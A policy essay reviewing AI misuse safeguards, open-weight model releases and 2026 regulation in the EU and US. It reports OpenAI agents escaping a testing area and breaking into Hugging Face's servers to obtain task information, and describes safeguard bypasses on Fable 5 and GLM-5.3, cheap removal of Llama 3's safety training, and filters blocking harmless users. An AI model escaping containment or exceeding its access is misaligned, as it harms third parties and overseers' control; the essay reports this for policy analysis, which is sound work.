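Anthropic has struggled with this problem. When it launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions but would sometimes catch harmless requests. The new filter in July made more mistakes during routine programming. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced blocks on biology by about 85%, while continuing to bar dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. With the invented figures, an 85% reduction would leave about 1,515 flagged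 requests, so it could in principle remove only mistakes, but the number of blocks alone can't show whether Anthropic's reduction did so.

Anthropic also changed its mind about which requests were too dangerous. Fable 5 went off the market in June after the Amazon researchers got it to look for software flaws. By September, Anthropic let anyone use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code, though it still blocked many riskier requests. The new policy may well be right, since programmers need to find flaws before they can fix them. But it means a filter's success rate depends heavily on what the company currently counts as harmful.

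In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, written for VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that many existing safeguards can miss extremist material because they look for obvious names and slogans, or for a few explicit harms such as weapons and attack planning. They also argue that jihadists, right-wing extremists, violent misogynists and people drawn to violence for nihilistic reasons use AI in different ways. They want developers to test models against the behaviour of particular kinds of extremist and to publish information about those tests.

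Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members lend this some support. A fighter can ask why a raid failed without mentioning the group or using its slogans. But filters that look for subtler signs would probably also stop more journalists, novelists and researchers, because extremists are a small share of users. Better tests would be useful even to a company that decided not to make its filters stricter, because it would know what they missed.

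### Sharing information about attackers

Czerwinsky and Macdonald also want AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs routinely. A social media company may notice extremist posts without knowing which model produced them, while the AI company may see the requests but not what happened to the answers. This sharing would resemble the information-sharing centres in computer security that the 2018 report pointed to.

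Some channels already exist, including a group that the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, set up for this purpose in early 2026. The Frontier Model Forum also brings together developers of leading AI models to share safety information. Czerwinsky and Macdonald would include outside researchers and people who work to prevent violence, partly because these groups often know about small websites that would never join an industry scheme. One example they want to follow is the Alan Turing Institute's collection of AI disinformation incidents.

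This would partly combine the evidence that different organisations hold separately, as Rebecca Hersman observed about Boko Haram. Privacy is an obvious difficulty. Mistakes, including those made by filters, would also do more harm if companies acted on each other's warnings, because an innocent person could lose several accounts.

### Reporting flaws before attackers use them

AI has complicated coordinated disclosure because people now find weaknesses in AI systems and also use AI to find weaknesses in ordinary software. Brundage and colleagues' discussion of disclosure mainly covered weaknesses in AI systems.

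Brundage and colleagues had asked what the equivalent of a software patch would be for AI. Anthropic addressed a weakness in Fable 5 by putting a better filter around the model. It could do this for every customer at once because the model ran under its control, which would not have been the case if people had downloaded it. The new filter also produced more false alarms.

Anthropic now has a scheme for security researchers to report ways around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Poireault, it has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft framework for judging how serious such a weakness is and how a developer should respond. A common scale would be useful. Anthropic said the technique Amazon reported had not exposed any abilities unique to its most powerful models, yet customers lost access to both models for more than two weeks because of the discovery.

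Anthropic said in June that its models had helped defenders in Project Glasswing to secure critically important software. But after someone finds a flaw, developers still have to fix it. If a researcher used AI to discover a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, the researcher would warn PHP's developers privately, and they would need time to prepare a fix.

If word of the flaw leaked before the fix was ready, attackers would know where to look, and AI could make the search much easier. PHP's developers also couldn't repair every website themselves, because whoever runs each server has to install the fix. Shorter deadlines might reduce the risk of a leak, but they would give volunteers and small companies less time to write a working fix.

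### OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers

Brundage and colleagues wanted a culture in which AI developers felt responsible for preventing misuse, and asked whether protecting whistleblowers might help. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, has raised doubts about how freely safety staff can speak. The company and the researchers disagree on almost all the important points.

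The dispute came after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing area and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, and nobody had told them to attack the site, so this wasn't malicious use in the 2018 report's sense. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

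OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or connect the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

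The researchers gave their version in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they believe their dealings with outsiders never went beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking to a news site information about OpenAI models whose reasoning might be harder to monitor. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI models can still be monitored, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

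Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruitment, failed to remove it when she asked, and mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. An employer can have good reasons to keep the details of an investigation confidential, and dismissed employees have an incentive to present their conduct favourably. The differences between the three cases fit OpenAI's claim that it found several violations, but they might also arise if the company had gone looking for reasons to dismiss people it found inconvenient.

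It isn't clear that whistleblower protection would have helped, because none of the three says they were exposing a crime or an employer's part in someone else's misuse of AI. Korbak's defence is instead that he was authorised to talk to METR. He and his colleagues say OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and they ask it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would be useful whichever side is right, because employees would know what to keep secret and OpenAI could more easily show that a dismissal was for breaking a rule.

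## Should powerful models and research be openly published?

An AI company that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, gives up most of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold risky work, and this has become their most disputed idea. OpenAI tried this approach a year after their report came out.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company had made four versions but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

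*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-2 in stages. Larger models tended to write better, so the company could see how people used a smaller model before it released a more capable one. Other researchers would also have time to prepare defences. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI, and one of them looked at how terrorists and extremists might use it.

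Critics thought the delay pointless or harmful, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he acknowledged the dangers but argued that researchers needed access to the models to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easily a criminal could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

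By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss misuse on public forums but had found no sign that they were making progress. It acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals are harder to watch. This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse. The Brown students had already published their model, so it's more likely that GPT-2 wasn't yet much use to criminals. OpenAI thought that producing convincing messages reliably still took a lot of human supervision.

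The delay did prompt researchers to discuss publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what to release and when. OpenAI contributed to the Partnership on AI's work on these norms, and Salesforce tried a process based on that work before publishing its model. The process evidently didn't require much caution, since Salesforce published in full and at once. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. If the developer decides, outside testers may fear losing access for reporting something unflattering.

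A staged release also fails if somebody leaks the model. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. The model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2018 report, noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their arguments from computer security, and asked whether those arguments applied to AI. Their paper concerns the "offence-defence balance" of knowledge, meaning whether publishing it gives more help to people who want to cause harm or to those trying to prevent it.

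Publication helps only those attackers who can use the knowledge but couldn't have obtained it otherwise. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a new method. If 20 could work it out for themselves, and 900 couldn't use it even after reading the paper, publishing the paper helps the other 80. If the researchers also release a finished program that 700 of the 1,000 can operate, including those 20, publication helps 680. These figures are invented to illustrate why a paper, its code and a trained model may call for different decisions.

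Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. Researchers sometimes say that they may as well publish because somebody else soon will, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could use it.

Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the danger, if a remedy exists, and if they can get it to the people at risk. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

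Other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time, with a system that had no master key. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

People often use AI to exploit weaknesses in how people deal with each other. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The crime worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that can't be patched the way software can. Software that detects fake speech might help, but a phone company would have to monitor calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When researchers filtered the output of Grover, a model built to write fake news, the articles that got through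 the filter were harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more harm than good to security, and that this would be more common than in computer security. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and medical progress, so a paper that makes crime slightly worse might still be worth publishing.

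They treated software as the easy case, but AI has since made it harder. The developers of the Firefox browser publish some repairs before users receive the update containing them. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The repairs still work once users receive them, but an attacker may be ready before then.

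### What a developer gives up with the weights

Weights are very expensive to produce, but they are only a file, and anyone who has a copy can make another. In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, George Balston explains that once a developer has published the weights, it can't repair, supervise or recall the copies. It also can't stop a criminal from using the model by closing an account, because the model can be run without one.

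Users who download a model's weights can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Palisade Research removed the safety training from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes, for less than a dollar. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out.

Cost limits criminals' use of open-weight models to some extent. Balston estimates that running one of the strongest open-weight models of July 2026 would require buying hardware for £220,000 to £260,000 or renting it for £31,000 to £34,000 a month. A large scam operation might be able to afford this. A lone fraudster probably couldn't, but could instead pay a company that runs such models for customers. Balston looked at the published documentation of five of these companies and found none that described a compulsory filter on every request and answer.

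The Chinese company Z.ai tried a modest staged release in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because of how capable it thought the model was at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners had access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

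Two weeks is very short compared with the nine months OpenAI took over GPT-2, a far weaker model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without refusing in a joint British and American evaluation.

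### How far behind are open-weight models?

If an open-weight model soon matches the best closed ones, restricting the closed ones only delays access to their abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards this delay as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with older closed models on hacking tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also identified closed models with abilities similar to GLM-5.2's. Epoch AI has measured the gap between open and closed models in hacking and across a wide range of abilities.

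| Tester and date | Abilities measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. It has narrowed on AISI's hacking tests, where it was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's overall average grew slightly between October 2025, when it was about three months, and May 2026.

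Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, which gave defenders a real advantage. Fasano and colleagues report that by late September, trusted defenders had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks by itself.

### The 2026 dispute

In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to alarm Silicon Valley, and some US officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many others signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that refused to sign.

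Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace, but argues that openness would still make AI safer because many more people could examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also credits open weights with allowing widespread red teaming.

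Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another co-author of the 2018 report, replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that he doubted open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The comparison with open-source software supports him, because people who use a browser generally want the security patch, whereas a criminal has no reason to install a safer version of a model.

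The signatories argued more persuasively that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and there was a good example that month. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site's engineers tried to analyse the attack with American models. According to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* (2026), safety filters couldn't distinguish the engineers from attackers and blocked them, so they used a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers. A company can approve security teams in advance for a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but many victims won't have applied before they are attacked.

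The letter also warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that a small number of people increasingly decide who may use frontier models, on national security grounds and on terms that outsiders can't see. Commercial interests complicate the argument, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps closed. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and both signed the letter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills.

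Amodei does not want to ban open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous abilities a public good, and points out that barring American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals. His main worry about misuse is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccinating a population would take years. He therefore wants governments to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He admits that China would have to take part.

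The letter instead favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This rule is sensible for a product a company can withdraw, but much riskier for published weights, because by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm, the model is on computers all over the world. Amodei's argument is stronger, at least for the most capable models, though someone other than the developer would have to decide what counts as passing.

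Others have proposed compromises. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes degrees of openness that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer open-weight models so that China doesn't dominate the field. Safer models might attract honest businesses, but an attacker could still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

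### Dependence on foreign models

Open weights offer some independence to countries without leading AI companies. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report writes that Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model so that it would own its adaptations.

The temporary American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 made this concern more urgent. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice, so users in allied countries lost access without warning. In University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski call this risk a "foreign kill switch". They recommend that Britain:

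- deploy frontier AI locally, without trying to build its own
- record the possible loss of access in national risk registers and procurement terms
- negotiate guarantees of access with other governments
- invest in AI skills that a medium-sized country can afford
- keep paying for basic computer security

The last of these is the safest investment, since it helps no matter who supplies the AI. Local deployment would be harder to arrange, because American companies would have to agree to run their best models in Britain, and the US government might object even if they did.

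Woodward and Rogoyski also doubt that open weights are a reliable fallback. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese models. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, it would control both Britain's main supply and its alternative. The think tank CFG objects that a country which relies on Chinese weights has merely exchanged one dependency for another. The new dependency is somewhat weaker, since nobody can switch off a copy in a British data centre, but new versions might stop coming. In October, China proposed export controls that would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, though not access to them online, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for open release days later, according to *China won’t stop its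 AI from going global* (2026), so China has not abandoned openness.

Because criminals can already get open-weight models, Balston proposes in his work for RUSI that the British government clarify how its investigatory powers apply to them. These powers let police and intelligence agencies intercept messages or demand records, for example. He also wants the authorities to prepare guidance, contacts and technical skills before the use of these models in serious crime becomes routine.

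The value of clearer police powers will probably depend largely on where a suspect runs the model. A company that runs it for customers may have records of the suspect's requests, while one that only rents out computers may know little more than who paid. A gang with its own hardware needs neither company. Clearer powers would therefore help most against criminals who choose the cheaper options of using a hosted model or renting computers. They would burden honest users less than limiting publication would, but they would do little to stop an attack that the police discover only afterwards.

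### What evidence would favour one side?

Balston notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. This may only be because OpenAI and Anthropic can detect misuse on their own computers, while nobody monitors private copies of open models, so the pattern may not weaken the case for restricting open ones. Police could correct some of this bias by recording which models they find on computers they seize. If open-weight models were rare in those records too, there would be less reason to restrict them.

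For biology, the most useful evidence would be a larger laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', using the best open-weight models of late 2026. If novices with a model did far better than those without one, that would be a strong reason to withhold the weights of similar models, even if publishing them helped programmers. Developers could strengthen the case for publication by showing that they can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model and that outsiders can't cheaply put it back. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as one promising approach.

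GLM-5.3 may provide evidence about whether releasing model weights contributes to hacking. Z.ai released its weights around the end of August, just before the autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported. The timing suggests a possible link, but some attackers were using resold access to other models, so investigators would need to establish which model each attacker used. A longer delay might have prevented some of the attacks if attackers often used GLM-5.3, but withholding the weights would have made little difference if most had bought resold access to closed models.

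## How far do current laws do what it asked of governments?

The European Union has the strictest rules of the governments compared here. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. California has a narrower law, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government and the British government mostly rely on developers to cooperate. In June, however, the US federal government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and did not publish its reasons.

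Some of this, such as requiring red teaming by law, goes beyond what Brundage and colleagues asked for in 2018. Governments have done much less about tracking computing power and using technical methods to protect personal data, both of which the report raised.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its heaviest duties fall on suppliers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can add models below this threshold, and a developer can try to show that a model above it doesn't pose such a risk.

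A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the EU's threshold. The number of operations is fairly easy to check but only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on virology papers might help a terrorist more than a large one trained to do office work.

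Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, which is much the same as red teaming. The EU therefore now requires, for the largest models, the one specific measure that Brundage and colleagues endorsed outright. These developers must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

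A Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, explains in more detail how to comply. Signatories agree to assess every such model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The first three are largely about malicious use. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

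#### Enforcement

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

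The office has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A company may well answer honestly because it could face a large fine, but 36 people can't independently check many of the answers.

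The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed why incident reports matter. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The EU has also set up a Scientific Panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to dangerous models. According to Uuk, its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the 2018 report. The panel is perhaps the closest match to the report's first recommendation, that policymakers work with technical researchers, because it has a defined role in law and doesn't depend on an official deciding to ask for advice.

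The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, also covers these breaches. An employee who reports something dangerous but lawful would have a weaker claim to protection.

#### Chatbots, deepfakes and delayed rules

Brundage and colleagues' "Blade Runner law" is now largely in force in the EU. Since 2 August, chatbot suppliers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, and companies whose systems generate text, sound, images or video must add a mark that software can detect. Companies had until 2 December to add these marks to the output of older systems. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on how to do this.

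The main weakness, already apparent in 2018, is that criminals can ignore the labelling rule. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can often leave out the mark. Labels may even make an unlabelled fake more convincing if people assume that everything artificial has one.

The EU has also acted on a harm that the 2018 report hardly discussed. On 2 December it began to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban is part of an amending law, the AI omnibus, which also delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. According to Yicai, the new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

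The delay affects two problems raised in the report, because the high-risk rules require protection against poisoned training data and deceptive inputs, and restrict how police use some kinds of AI. Member states will have to do much of the enforcement, but by March only eight of the 27 had told the Commission whom to contact about it. The deadline was August 2025. Even when the rules apply, they will not cover AI used only for national security, so intelligence agencies will fall outside them, although government surveillance was one of the main political threats described in the 2018 report.

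### Voluntary testing in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

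The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, uses a secret test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are covered. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of this assessment and may not learn the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that being labelled a covered model "isn't voluntary at all". The label is indeed involuntary, but the order attaches no duty to it. It would burden developers mainly if officials used it for another purpose, such as deciding which models to put under export controls.

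Officials finished a draft of the scheme in August but decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at a White House meeting agreed to the scheme, according to Fortune (2026), but the public doesn't know its thresholds or who the trusted partners are.

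There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them. Hiding the general threshold is harder to justify, because a smaller company can't prepare for a rule it hasn't seen. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the method, and finding them was part of what Brundage and colleagues hoped collaboration would achieve.

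The order's test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered model. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, partly fills this gap because it tests models for national security risks more generally. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

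Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which lets officials see what a model would do if a criminal got around its safeguards. But a developer can decline to take part, and CAISI can't stop a release because of a bad result.

#### Help for defenders

Other parts of the June order resemble ideas in the 2018 report more closely. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from AI companies, to find software flaws, confirm they are real and coordinate repairs. This could help the volunteers who have to fix the flaws that AI finds, especially if the clearinghouse also paid for the repairs.

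The Federal Register text also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to obtain for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Brundage and colleagues had worried about this sort of organisation.

Trump also ordered the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order creates no new crime and relies on existing laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. One of these laws is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which critics said in 2018 put honest security researchers at legal risk. The order does not exempt such researchers, so it could discourage some of the people the clearinghouse needs.

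In October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The 2018 report recommended consulting a wide range of people, as this does, but consultation doesn't oblige anybody to change a model or a policy.

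### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the government chose a voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic employees who weren't citizens, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it suspended both models for everyone.

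The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that its legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but they were usually about particular customers, and none before this order had applied to every foreigner in the world.

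The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the order restricted Anthropic's customers without depriving attackers of much. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has published nothing outsiders could use to check it.

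The Commerce Department approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. It dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says it will give officials early access to its most important new models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, and tell them quickly about serious misuse. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

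Under pressure, one company thus gave the government much of what the June scheme asks all developers to offer voluntarily. Other companies had reason to take note, but they may also become less willing to tell officials about a weakness if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

Just Security also mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had declared a supply chain risk in February. No public evidence proves that it was. A published rule that applied to every developer would make it much easier to tell a security decision from a punishment.

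Such a rule would need a way to judge how serious a weakness is. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale with four criteria: how much the weakness adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can use it, and how easily they can find out about it. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. The scale does not yet specify what score should justify taking a model off the market, which was the main question in June.

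### California, New York and Congress

The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The table compares the versions of the two laws that the governors agreed to in 2025 with the EU's rules.

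| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers that use over 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Large developers, on similar terms |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, prevent theft, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
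| Time allowed to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
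| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California's law makes a company keep to its own published framework, but does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. It therefore gives legal force to the voluntary frameworks that the leading developers already had. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and explains why. The fine is also small for the companies concerned, since $1 million is 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Bad publicity would probably cost such a company more.

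The law concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition suits biological weapons but leaves out nearly all the phishing and fraud that the 2018 report expected AI to make cheaper. A gang that took £500 from each of 100,000 people would steal £50 million, far below the $1 billion threshold, even if a court treated all the thefts as one incident.

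California also protects employees who assess or manage serious AI risks when they report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. This goes further than Brundage and colleagues, who only asked whether such protections might apply to AI. The law would probably not have helped Tomek Korbak in his dispute with OpenAI, because he was dealing with METR, a private non-profit.

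Congress may override the state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending some state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

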